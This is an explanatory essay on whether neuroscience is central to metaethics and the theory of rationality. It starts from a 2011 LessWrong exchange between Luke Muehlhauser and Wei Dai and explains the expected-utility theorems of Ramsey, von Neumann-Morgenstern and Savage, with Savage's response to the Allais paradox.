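# Is neuroscience central to metaethics and the theory of rationality? The argument from decision theory's past successes

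## What is the dispute, and where did it arise?

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean, whether any of them are true, how anyone could know them and how they motivate people. It differs from normative ethics, the study of which acts are right and which outcomes are good. Two people can agree on the normative question of whether a doctor was wrong to lie to a dying patient, but disagree on the metaethical question of whether the sentence "the doctor did wrong" states a fact or only expresses the speaker's disapproval.

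The theory of rationality deals with what it makes sense to believe and do, given one's evidence and aims. Someone who expects rain, hates getting wet and hardly minds carrying an umbrella makes a mistake, though not a moral one, by leaving it at home. Decision theory, the formal part of this subject, deals with what it is rational to choose, given one's beliefs and preferences. Its usual rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose this person puts the chance of rain at 70 per cent and assigns utilities of minus 10 to a soaking, zero to a dry walk without an umbrella and minus 1 to carrying one. Going without the umbrella has an expected utility of minus 7 and taking it has an expected utility of minus 1, so by this rule the person should take it.

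Normative ethics and decision theory are normative: they concern how one ought to think or act. Metaethics is about claims of that kind. Psychology and neuroscience are descriptive, since they concern how people in fact think and act, and what happens in their heads when they do. In *What is Metaethics?*, the writer Luke Muehlhauser (2011) distinguished the question "What is right?" from "What do people think is right?", and allowed that an answer to one can inform the other. The statistician Leonard Savage's response to the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles on which many people break the rules of expected utility, illustrates the difference. Savage broke the rules of his own theory and then, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, convinced himself that he had made an error. How he chose is a descriptive fact, but his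 conclusion that he ought to have chosen otherwise is a normative claim, which he reached by reasoning about the gambles.

The dispute is over whether neuroscience is central to metaethics and the theory of rationality. One argument that it is not starts from the history of decision theory, whose founders made much progress with axioms and proofs. The argument goes back to a brief exchange between two people on an internet forum in June 2011.

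### The exchange of June 2011

The dispute arose on LessWrong, a forum whose members discuss reasoning, philosophy and artificial intelligence. Muehlhauser had spent the spring posting a series there on metaethics and pieces on the neuroscience of pleasure and desire. In the comments under a post by another member, Will Sawin, Muehlhauser had a long discussion with Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory.

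Most of that discussion was about definitions. Muehlhauser recommended an exercise called Rationalist's Taboo, in which a speaker has to restate a claim without the disputed word. Dai asked whether he had tried it on people confused about morality and whether it had helped. Muehlhauser said he had, and that most people, unless they were theists, came to see that they did not know what they meant by "morally good".

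Dai made his remark about neuroscience alongside that question, almost as an aside. He wrote that John von Neumann, Savage, Gary Drescher and Eliezer Yudkowsky had made clear progress on the nature of rationality using little or no neuroscience. He granted that morality has no such successes to serve as a guide, but his intuition was still that the focus on neuroscience was misguided.

"Clear progress" is much easier to grant for von Neumann and Savage than for Drescher and Yudkowsky. Von Neumann, who was a mathematician, and Savage produced theorems that economists and statisticians still teach. Drescher is an AI researcher who wrote a book on choice and ethics, and Yudkowsky wrote the essays that form the core of LessWrong, but neither has comparable standing in academic decision theory.

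Muehlhauser mostly conceded the point. He said that if he seemed to be focusing on neuroscience, it was because of which four months of his work people had looked at, and that he thought neuroscience less central to metaethics and rationality than those months might suggest. He added his own reason, which was that humans, with their biological brains, are strange agents. Unless they end the history of intelligence, he argued, they will be a tiny minority of all the rational and moral agents that ever exist in the part of the universe that events on Earth can affect.

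The two held similar views on the place of neuroscience but disagreed about meaning, and that disagreement bears on neuroscience more than their explicit remarks about it do. Dai imagined a deontologist, someone who thinks that morality consists of duties, who defines "should" as "obligatory, given certain axioms". A questioner points out that a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would define it differently, perhaps as "maximises expected utility". The deontologist and the consequentialist plainly disagree, but if each definition captured what its owner meant, they would just be talking past each other. So the deontologist has to admit that he meant something else by "should", something he cannot yet define. This argument requires no laboratory evidence, and it does seem to establish something about moral language.

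Elsewhere in the thread, Muehlhauser told a story that supports the opposite view. Roger thinks "morally good" means whatever produces the greatest pleasure for the greatest number. A philosopher asks him whether it would be good to wire everyone to a pleasure machine and fire them into deep space, where nobody could interfere with them. Roger withdraws his definition and suggests that "morally good" means whatever satisfies people's wants. The philosopher then describes a simulation that makes everyone believe their wants are satisfied, and Roger withdraws that definition too. Muehlhauser thought philosophers had repeated this process for centuries because it depends on intuitions, and they had paid little attention to the science of how intuitions work.

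That is a better reason to study brains than any Dai was objecting to. If philosophers test moral theories against intuitions, someone should find out how those intuitions work. Still, Roger did not entirely fail, because he twice learned, just by thinking, what he does not mean.

### Muehlhauser's programme

Muehlhauser had announced the series in April with *Heading Toward* (2011). A few months earlier he had predicted that people could solve metaethics within fifteen years. Now he thought they could solve much of it immediately, and he gave three reasons. The neuroscience of pleasure and desire had not existed two decades before, when researchers still thought dopamine was the brain's pleasure chemical. Philosophers such as Peter Railton and Frank Jackson had worked out detailed ways of reducing moral facts to natural ones only in the 1980s and 1990s. And few philosophers played Taboo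 persistently. He was in a hurry because he wanted to know what values to give an AI powerful enough to decide what happens to everyone else, and he wanted to know before anyone built one.

Muehlhauser's method was first to replace the moral words in a question with what the speaker means by them, until only a scientific question was left. If something still felt unanswered, he would then look for the mental process that produced the feeling. He expected the objection that morality is entirely normative and that cognitive science cannot dissolve a normative question. He answered that he would examine the process behind that intuition too. This answer is a little hasty, because explaining why people find a claim compelling doesn't settle whether it is true. People also have mental processes that make them find true claims compelling.

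Pleasure and desire are relevant at the first step. Muehlhauser's view, which he called pluralistic moral reductionism, was that people use moral words in many ways, and that in several of these uses the words refer to natural facts. One candidate was desirism, which assesses desires by whether they tend to fulfil or thwart other desires. Facts about how desire works help make moral claims true or false for someone who uses "good" in that way, but not for someone who uses it to mean obedience to a rule.

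Even in April, he did not claim that neuroscience was indispensable. A sceptical reader of *Heading Toward* wrote that he could not see how the finer details of pleasure and desire in the brain could matter to the question. He replied that they were not crucial for metaethics but were useful for illustrating what a moral reduction might look like. His concession to Dai in June was consistent with this, but it fits poorly with the announcement, which lists neuroscience first among its reasons for optimism.

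At the end of August 2011, Muehlhauser wrote that he had dealt with the easy part of metaethics, which careful attention to words could settle, and set out his plan for the later posts. He would first survey research on how human values work in brain and behaviour, how to extract people's preferences from their brain activity, and how to extrapolate from people's present values to those they would hold if they knew more and had thought for longer. He would then describe the open problems and invite others to work on them together, as mathematicians had done in the online Polymath projects. One reader did not object to the survey of brain research but remarked that most of the experiments used monkeys and revealed little about culture or deliberation, so "the neuroscience of primate values" would be a more accurate name.

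The rest of the series did not appear for years. In *No-Nonsense Metaethics*, Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog, 2017) said he had meant to go on to "empathic metaethics" but had never got around to it. *Quick thoughts on empathic metaethics* (2017) became the concluding post instead. In what he called austere metaethics, the questioner first says what they mean by "right", and the metaethicist then tells them which acts fit that meaning. Empathic metaethics was for questioners who do not know what they mean, which, judging by Muehlhauser's experience with Taboo, is nearly everyone. He proposed to help them by decoding the mental processes that generate moral questions, but noted that the neuroscience needed to do this was unfinished.

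In 2011, Muehlhauser did not write the part of the programme that most needed brain research, so the programme's history is no evidence either way on whether such research would have worked. One reader had already identified the difficulty. Even someone with complete knowledge of the brain, and a full trace of the neural events that lead a person to ask what is right, would need a rule for reading meanings, or reasons, off those events to reach an answer. It is hard to see how the trace could supply that rule.

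### The argument in four premises

Nobody in the thread laid the argument out in full. Dai's comment and Muehlhauser's reply together yield something like this:

1. Past success: von Neumann, Savage and some later writers made clear progress in understanding rationality.
2. Method: they made it with axioms, proofs and conceptual argument, and with little or no neuroscience.
3. Carry-over: morality is enough like rationality that the approach which worked for one will probably suit the other.
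4. Human atypicality: human brains are an unusual case among the minds that could exist or will exist, so facts about them reveal little about rationality or morality as such.

Therefore, neuroscience is not central to metaethics or to the theory of rationality.

Premises 1 and 2 are historical claims, and one can check them against the books. If they are true, people got this far without neuroscience, but it doesn't follow that anyone can get much further without it. Johannes Kepler worked out the orbits of the planets from observations Tycho Brahe had made with the naked eye, and nobody infers from this that telescopes are marginal to astronomy. The inference works only if the remaining questions about rationality resemble the ones theorists have already answered.

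The argument about morality depends mostly on premise 3, which Dai did not really assert. He gave his own view of morality as an intuition, and his admission that morality lacks comparable successes could count against the premise. Perhaps nobody had applied formal methods to morality with enough skill. Or perhaps able people had tried and got little, which would suggest that morality differs from decision theory. An obvious candidate for the difference is that decision theorists take a person's preferences as given and work out what follows from them, whereas much of moral philosophy is about which things are worth preferring. In the premise's favor, both subjects are normative, and neither looks at first sight like the study of one species.

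Muehlhauser's point that humans are atypical is independent of the rest of the argument, so someone could accept or reject it whether or not they think decision theory has succeeded. It combines a forecast about the distant future, conditional on intelligent life surviving, with the assumption that a theory of rationality or morality ought to cover all agents. The point depends more on the assumption than on the forecast, because if morality turned out to be something that only creatures much like humans have, it would not matter how many other minds there were.

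### Central or only relevant

The dispute so far depends on the meaning of "central", which neither man defined. A science could reasonably be called central to a subject when people cannot answer the subject's main questions, or justify their answers, without it. It is relevant when its findings should change how confident someone is in some of the answers. Relevance is a much weaker condition, and the four premises barely count against it. The economist Bernheim took a similar position about his own field in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics* (2008). He held that studying how the brain makes decisions could contribute to economics, including its normative questions, although people often misunderstand and overstate that contribution.

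How relevant brain research is to morality also depends on which metaethical view is correct. As *What is Metaethics?* explains, naturalists hold that natural facts make moral claims true, and they tend to think that people can discover moral facts through science. Non-naturalists tend to rely on intuition instead. Error theorists think that all claims ascribing moral properties are false, so on their view there are no moral facts for brain research to help discover. One cannot say how much neuroscience matters to metaethics, then, without taking sides in metaethics, at least a little.

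There are at least four ways in which facts about the brain could matter, and they differ a good deal in strength.

The boldest approach treats facts about the brain as direct evidence for how one ought to choose or act. Suppose researchers found that the brain represents an option's worth by the rate at which certain neurons fire. Someone might then propose the firing rate as a natural unit of utility and use it to add up the good of different people. But this also requires the moral premise that a spike in one person's neurons counts for as much as a spike in another's.

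A more modest use of neuroscience is to explain why people make the judgements they do. In one experiment that Muehlhauser lists, researchers applied a magnetic field to a brain region involved in thinking about other minds, and the subjects then gave less weight to what the person they were judging had believed. Such an explanation is descriptive. It begins to bear on whether a judgement is correct when someone adds a claim about reliability, for instance that a certain process tends to mislead. Such a claim is easy to check for a visual illusion, because one can measure the lines with a ruler, but it is much less clear what one could check moral judgements against.

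Facts about the brain might also limit what anyone can demand of people. Many philosophers hold that people have no duty to do what they cannot do. On this view, if people could act only from self-interest, they would have no duty to act from concern for others. Similarly, in the case of rationality, if no human brain could check all of its beliefs against one another in a lifetime, it would be odd to blame anybody for an inconsistency that only such a check would reveal. A theorist can reply that perfect consistency remains the ideal, and that human limits only show how far people fall short of it. Even a firm limit only rules out some demands and doesn't establish which of the remaining ones are right.

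Finally, brain research could supply data on what humans value, which is what Muehlhauser wanted from it by August 2011. The objection that humans are atypical doesn't apply to this use, because the question is about humans. It is still an open question whether brain scans can show anything about people's values that one could not learn more easily by watching what they choose and asking them why.

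## What did von Neumann and Savage prove, and how?

The advice to take the umbrella depended on giving a soaking a utility of minus 10. If the utility had been minus 1.2, the person would still rank the three outcomes in the same order. But going without the umbrella would have an expected utility of minus 0.84, against minus 1 for taking it, so under the rule, the better choice would be to leave it at home. Anyone who wants to use the rule therefore has to explain why minus 10 is the right number.

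In the first decades of the twentieth century, many economists came to think that nobody could explain what the sizes of utilities meant. Ordinalists such as Vilfredo Pareto held that people's choices were the only secure evidence about their utilities, and choices seemed to reveal only an order. If someone picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk, then utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit those choices, but so do 100, 0 and minus 8, to use an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Expected utility is an average, which depends on the sizes of the numbers as well as their order, so if utility is only an order, it makes no sense to tell people to maximise expected utility.

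To answer the ordinalists, the defenders of utility needed only an interval scale, on which the zero and the unit are arbitrary but the relative sizes of gaps are meaningful. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 is 68, so "twice as hot" means nothing on these scales, but the gap between 10 and 30 degrees Celsius is twice the gap between 10 and 20 on both. Expected utility needs nothing stronger, because multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number and adding a constant changes every expected utility in the same way and leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. The defenders therefore had to find a kind of choice that reveals how large one gap in utility is compared with another.

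### Ramsey's method

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, found such choices in 1926 by looking at bets. Bets are hard to interpret because whether a person accepts one depends both on how likely they think a result is and on how much they want the prize. Someone who turns down a bet on rain may doubt that it will rain, or may not want the prize. Ramsey found a way to measure the belief and the desire together.

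He began with a proposition whose truth the person does not care about for its own sake, for instance that the number of stars is even. Call it N, and take two prizes, a bicycle and a kettle, of which the person prefers the bicycle. One bet pays the bicycle if N is true and the kettle if it is false. Another pays the kettle if N is true and the bicycle if it is false. If the person does not mind which bet they get, and ranks bets by expected utility, then with p for their degree of belief in N,

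p·u(bicycle) + (1 − p)·u(kettle) = p·u(kettle) + (1 − p)·u(bicycle).

Since the two utilities differ, p has to be 1/2.

We can now use N to measure desires. We set the utility of the kettle at 0 and that of the bicycle at 1. If the person values a radio exactly as much as an even bet between the bicycle and the kettle, the radio has a utility of 1/2. If they value a lamp exactly as much as an even bet between the radio and the kettle, the lamp has a utility of 1/4. Further bets of this kind can measure utilities as finely as we like.

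Utilities in turn make it possible to measure other beliefs. Suppose the person is indifferent between getting the lamp for certain and a bet that pays the bicycle if it rains tomorrow and the kettle if it does not. In general, if someone is indifferent between a for certain and a bet that pays b if X is true and c otherwise, their degree of belief in X is

(u(a) − u(c)) / (u(b) − u(c)).

Here that comes to (1/4 − 0)/(1 − 0), so the person believes to degree 1/4 that it will rain.

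Ramsey listed eight axioms under which the method works. Anyone who satisfies them has exactly one set of degrees of belief, which obey the laws of probability, and one set of utilities, apart from the choice of zero and unit. But some of the axioms amount to assuming that suitable propositions and prizes exist. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* complains, it is hard to see why it is irrational to have no prize that one values exactly halfway between a kettle and a bicycle.

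Ramsey left the details unfinished because he thought that completing them would be like calculating to seven decimal places a result valid only to two. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, holds him partly responsible for the neglect that followed, but thinks some of the essay surpasses later work. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a postscript written in 1929, the year before he died, Ramsey moved away from treating degrees of belief as psychology. He now read the laws of probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

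### The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern

Von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version in 1944, in a book on game theory that he wrote with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They compared the study of utility in their day with the early study of heat, when people could feel that one body was warmer than another but could not tell by how much. They thought it rash to conclude from this that nobody would ever be able to measure the difference.

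The simplification was to use lotteries whose chances the agent knows, so that only the desires remain to be measured. Write A ≻ B if the agent prefers A to B, A ∼ B if the agent is indifferent, and pA + (1 − p)B for a lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. A, B and C can be outcomes or lotteries. In their usual modern form, the axioms are these:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options. Exactly one of A ≻ B, B ≻ A and A ∼ B is true.
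- Transitivity: if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C, and likewise for indifference.
- Continuity: nothing is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it would still decide the matter. If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B and B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third makes no difference to which is better. If A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for any C and any p above 0, and likewise for indifference.

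Continuity requires anyone who prefers two pounds to one pound, and one pound to death, to accept some tiny chance of death for the sake of the extra pound. People already take such risks when they cross busy roads for things worth less than a pound, so the requirement is more reasonable than it can look at first.

A further assumption, which some textbooks list as a fifth axiom, is that only the final chances matter. A coin toss whose prize is a second coin toss for a car is then worth as much as a single one-in-four chance of the car, though someone who enjoys suspense might prefer the two tosses.

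Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies these conditions if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that for any two lotteries L and M

L ≻ M exactly when EU(L) > EU(M).

EU(L), the expected utility of L, is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), where L gives outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. The function u is also unique, except for its zero and unit. If u represents the agent's preferences in this way, so does any function v = au + b with a greater than 0, and no other function does. Utility therefore has an interval scale, which the ordinalists had denied. Results of this kind, called representation theorems, show that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility.

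An example shows both how to use the theorem and why it is true. Suppose a cellist could end up with a seat in her home orchestra, a job teaching at a school, or no work, and prefers them in that order. Let u(seat) = 1 and u(no work) = 0. She must choose between the teaching job for certain and a lottery that gives her the seat with probability p and no work otherwise. She takes the lottery when p is 0.9 and the job when p is 0.5, and at some value in between she is indifferent. If that value is 0.7, then u(teaching) = 0.7, because the lottery has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.

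She then has to choose between two cities, and the chances there are as follows.

| | Seat | Teaching | No work | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern city | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.61 |
| Southern city | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66 |

If she obeys the axioms, she prefers the southern city. Nobody had to ask her about the cities to find this out, but her ranking of the three futures alone would not have settled it. Had she been indifferent at 0.5 instead of 0.7, she would have preferred the northern city, by 0.55 to 0.5.

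This is because she regards the teaching job as exactly as good as a 0.7 chance of the seat. By independence, she can swap one for the other inside any lottery without making it better or worse. After the swap, the southern city offers only the seat or no work, and the chance of the seat is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.66. The same swap gives the northern city a 0.61 chance. Both lotteries now have the same two prizes, and she prefers the one with the better chance of the better prize. Her expected utility for each city is the chance of the seat that she would regard as equally good. Most of the proof shows that this method always works. Continuity guarantees a point of indifference for every outcome between the best and the worst, and completeness and transitivity keep the comparisons consistent.

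The 0.7 reflects the cellist's point of indifference, and it does not mean that teaching would make her 70 per cent as happy as the orchestra would. A cautious person and a bold one could expect equal enjoyment from the job and still have different points of indifference. Nor can her 0.7 be compared with anyone else's. Von Neumann and Morgenstern insisted that they had found no basis for comparing the utilities of different people, a gap that becomes important when John Harsanyi applies the axioms to morality. The theorem concerns only the pattern of the cellist's preferences, so she need not do any arithmetic to arrive at them.

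### Savage's theory

Few decisions come with known chances. A woman wondering whether a particular business partner will prove honest has no long run of identical partnerships from which to calculate the chance. Savage wanted a theory that covered such decisions too. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, describe his work as combining the derivation of probabilities from bets, by Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, with von Neumann and Morgenstern's derivation of utilities from known probabilities. This slightly understates Ramsey's contribution, since he had already shown how to measure both probabilities and utilities, but Savage worked the theory out in full.

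Savage begins *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, revised from the 1954 edition) with three notions. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant to the decision. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person deciding. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. His example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten.

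| Act | If the sixth egg is good | If it is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, a good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

The table contains no probabilities or utilities. Savage wanted to derive both from the person's preferences among acts, and he laid down seven postulates for those preferences.

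The first, P1, is completeness and transitivity again. P2 is the sure-thing principle, which Savage introduced with the example of a businessman considering whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy even though he does not know who will win. Savage thought hardly any other principle of decision outside logic was so easy to accept.

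The postulate differs slightly from the story. Under it, a choice between two acts should not depend on states in which both give the same result. Pawitan and Lee point out that the businessman compares only two acts, whereas the postulate relates two pairs of acts. They illustrate the postulate with bets on a race between three horses.

| Bet | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
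| On B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On A or C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On B or C | $0 | $100 | $100 |

If C wins, a bet on A and a bet on B both pay nothing, while bets on "A or C" and "B or C" both pay $100. C's winning therefore makes no difference to which bet in each pair is better. If C loses, "A or C" pays the same as A, and "B or C" pays the same as B. So by P2, anyone who prefers the bet on B to the bet on A must also prefer "B or C" to "A or C".

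These preferences already come close to giving us probabilities. If a person would rather stake a prize on B than on A, they presumably think B is more likely to win. P2 ensures that these comparisons behave as comparisons of probability should, because adding C's chance of winning to both sides never changes which side is larger.

P3 and P4 separate beliefs from desires. Under P3, the person ranks consequences the same way whatever the state of the world. An umbrella is worth more in the rain than in the sun, so a careful user of the theory would list "a dry walk" as the consequence, not "an umbrella". Under P4, the person's choice of which event to bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. If they would rather bet on B than on A for $100, they would also do so for $200. Without P4, someone might prefer to bet on B when the prize was a car and on A when it was a bottle of wine, so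 their choices would not show which event they thought likelier. P5 only rules out a person who is indifferent to everything.

The first five postulates yield judgements that one event is more likely than another, and P6 allows these judgements to be turned into numerical probabilities. It requires that if a person prefers one act to another, they can divide the world into events so small that changing an act's outcome in any one of them would not reverse the preference. A long series of coin tosses provides such events. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 sequences. Suppose a woman has no preference about which sequence to bet on, so that each has a probability of 1/1,024 for her. Suppose also that she would rather bet on rain tomorrow than on any list of 307 sequences, but would rather bet on a list of 308 than on rain. Her probability of rain then lies between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or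 about 0.30. With 20 tosses, one could measure it to within a millionth.

Once every event has a probability, an act with a finite number of possible consequences is a lottery, so Savage could use much the same proof as von Neumann and Morgenstern to show that there is a utility function for such acts. His last postulate, P7, extends the result to acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

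As Pawitan and Lee state the whole theorem, a person's preferences satisfy the seven postulates if and only if there are a probability function P and a utility function U such that the person prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility. The expected utility of an act f with finitely many possible consequences is the sum of P(f leads to x) × U(x) over every consequence x. Each person has only one such P, and U is again unique apart from its zero and unit. Two people can satisfy every postulate and still assign quite different probabilities to the same event. Savage expected this, and doubted that reasoning alone would ever bring everyone to agree.

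### What they achieved

Von Neumann and Morgenstern complained that nobody had given a satisfactory account of rational behaviour. People had a vague ideal that a sensible person weighs how good each outcome would be against how likely it is. After Savage, this ideal had a precise version, with conditions for checking a set of preferences and a way to recover the weights from choices. The theory also relied on evidence the ordinalists accepted, because it used people's choices rather than their own reports of how strongly they wanted something.

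The proofs apply to any agent with preferences, whatever the agent is made of. Savage noted that the theory might fit families, companies or nations, possibly better than it fits individual people. A company has no brain, but its decisions can violate transitivity. Neither proof would have to change if neurons turned out to work quite differently from how textbooks describe them, and this is the strongest support for Dai's remark.

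The work was also influential. According to Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* (2011), the model of rational behaviour in neoclassical economics is a person who maximises subjective expected utility and revises beliefs by the rules of probability. In statistics, Pawitan and Lee credit Savage with making it respectable to start an analysis from a subjective probability.

Utilities and beliefs are "measurable" only with some qualification, because the methods depend on what a person would choose in a vast number of situations, most of which never arise, and because offering someone a choice can change what they believe. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a person who has to choose between peace in Syria and a lottery that yields either peace in Syria or the ability to play the piano. Anyone who believed this choice was real would have learned something astonishing about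 the world, so their answer would be a poor guide to what they thought before. The textbook concludes that von Neumann and Ramsey showed at best how to get utilities and beliefs from a person's present ranking of the options, which is not quite the same as getting them from behaviour.

### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem has any bearing on what to prefer. Someone who prefers getting soaked to staying dry, and breaking a leg to either, can satisfy every axiom. According to expected utility theory, they should then choose whatever gives them the best chance of breaking a leg. If something is wrong with such a person, we need another theory to explain what.

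The theorems also don't show that anyone has to accept the axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result implies that rational people rank lotteries by expected utility only if we also assume that rational people's preferences satisfy the axioms and that the function u measures what a person really wants. The second assumption is needed because preferences alone don't show that expected utility is the quantity the person cares about. If all of someone's utilities are positive, ranking lotteries by the square of expected utility gives exactly the same order.

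The first addition is harder to defend for some axioms than for others. Transitivity looks like a requirement of rationality, but P6 does not, because a creature that could distinguish only a few hundred states of the world would violate it without making any mistake. Able critics, including Allais, have disputed completeness and independence.

Savage's theory also leaves a practical gap. Taken literally, it has each person choose a single plan for the rest of their life, with every contingency foreseen. Savage called this ridiculous and said nobody could plan even a picnic that way. In practice people must isolate a small problem, such as the one with the eggs, and he could give no general rule for doing so. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, went further and described an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares the decision at hand with a gambler's decision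 in a game of pure chance. He held that the analogy may or may not be convincing, and that sometimes a different argument is better.

Savage admitted that he did not see how he could really refute someone who reasons logically but whose tastes lead them to break the postulates. He could only describe his own case. When he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt uncomfortable in much the same way as when he caught himself in a contradiction, and when he compared the three preferences, he found that he no longer held at least one of them. Someone else could examine the same three preferences and keep them all without contradicting anything Savage had proved.

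## Did their method do without facts about human minds?

Savage needed support for the postulates themselves to persuade someone who keeps all three circular preferences. He mostly appealed to his readers, expecting that people who thought the postulates over would want to obey them. In May 1952, over lunch at a conference in Paris, the French economist Maurice Allais tested this expectation on Savage himself.

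### Two choices over lunch

Allais described two imaginary choices, one between Gambles 1 and 2 and the other between Gambles 3 and 4. Savage later gave the prizes in dollars, and Dietrich and colleagues multiply his amounts by about ten to get their value in 2020.

| | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | – | 100% | – |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | – | 11% | 89% |
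| Gamble 4 | 10% | – | 90% |

Savage chose Gambles 1 and 4, and he thought many of his readers would do the same. When a large fortune is guaranteed, a chance at a larger one doesn't seem worth even a 1 per cent risk of ending up with nothing. In the second choice, the person will probably win nothing either way and the chances of winning are nearly equal, but Gamble 4 has a prize five times as big.

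No utilities fit both choices. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, winning $500,000 a utility of x and winning $2,500,000 a utility of 1. If someone who maximises expected utility prefers Gamble 1, then x > 0.1 + 0.89x, so 0.11x > 0.1. If they also prefer Gamble 4, then 0.1 > 0.11x, which contradicts the first result.

Savage wrote that anyone who has tentatively accepted a normative theory must study the cases where it seems to lead them astray and settle each one by reflection. He thought deduction would usually be of little relevance. He was right to concede this, because the algebra showed him that he had to give something up but could not show him what.

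His reflection started from a lottery with 100 equally likely tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, it makes no difference which gamble Savage picked in either pair, so he set those tickets aside. On tickets 1 to 11, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Both choices therefore came down to whether he would give up a gift of $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. Savage thought this reduction had a claim to be objective. The answer was a matter of taste, and he found that he would keep the $500,000. He still preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, but he now preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. A bolder person could follow the same steps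 and end up with Gambles 2 and 4, because the sure-thing principle requires only that the two answers match.

In Dietrich and colleagues' reconstruction, very little of this process is inference. Savage looked at the eleven tickets and noticed, without deducing it, that he would keep the $500,000. From that preference, and his indifference about the other 89 tickets, he inferred that he should prefer Gamble 3. He then briefly had two opposite preferences between Gambles 3 and 4. The old one faded when he compared them, without further inference, much as one of his circular preferences had. The new preference was also no more secure than the reaction to the eleven tickets it was based on, and that reaction was as automatic as his first response to Allais.

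Savage nevertheless said that he had corrected an error. He compared himself to a man who is buying a car for $2,134.56 and is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the difference in price seems trifling. The man then reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it.

The analogy is apt, though it may not help Savage. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that both cases involve diminishing sensitivity, a tendency to feel a given difference less when it is added to a larger amount. Ninety-odd dollars seem little beside two thousand and a lot beside nothing. Likewise, one percentage point seems little between 89 and 90 per cent and a lot between zero and 1. The list of probabilities draws attention to the first comparison and the ticket table to the second, but Savage's account doesn't establish which comparison is mistaken. He had not misread the gambles,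 and he had all the information that his theory treats as relevant. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that he endorsed the new preference because he approved of the table, the format in which he had written his theory.

The table has a further problem, which Mongin (2019) reports in *The Allais paradox* and credits to the economist Ole Hagen. The same gambles can be put on the 100 tickets in other ways. Suppose we leave Gamble 3 on tickets 1 to 11 but move Gamble 4's ten winning tickets to numbers 91 to 100. The chances are unchanged, but Gambles 3 and 4 now differ on 21 tickets, and the second choice no longer looks like the first. Mongin therefore calls Savage's argument specious.

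That seems too harsh. If a person cares only about the prizes and their chances, it can't matter to them which tickets win, and Savage may use whichever arrangement is clearest. But this requires an extra premise, the reduction principle, that preferences between uncertain acts depend only on how probable each outcome is. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) proposed refocusing the dispute between Allais and Savage on this principle and on transitivity. A person could accept everything Savage wrote about the ticket table and still choose Gambles 1 and 4 as Allais described them, if they think it matters which prizes fall on the same ticket. They might want to avoid the regret of seeing the other gamble win.

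### What Allais wanted to show

Allais said that the only problem was whether a rational man should follow the rule of maximising expected utility. Mongin, who went through the proceedings of the Paris conference, finds that almost nobody there defended expected utility as a description of behaviour. Only Milton Friedman made a sustained attempt. Paul Samuelson, who was on Savage's side, called the hypothesis "rather insignificant" for explaining what real people do. Allais's opponents had already given up the descriptive claim, so he had no need to refute it. Textbooks still usually present his example as evidence that people do not maximise expected utility. If that were its point, Savage could reply that his theory was normative, and the two would hardly disagree.

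Allais defined a rational person as someone whose choices form a consistent order, who uses objective probabilities where these exist, and who never picks a gamble when another is at least as likely to reach every level of winnings and more likely to reach some. Expected utility does not follow from this definition. His opponents could answer that he had defined the word to suit himself, much as he complained they had. Mongin conjectures that this may be why Allais added what he called an experimental definition of rationality, which was to look at the behavior of people whom others generally regard as rational. Allais claimed that a very prudent person of this kind would choose Gambles 1 and 4.

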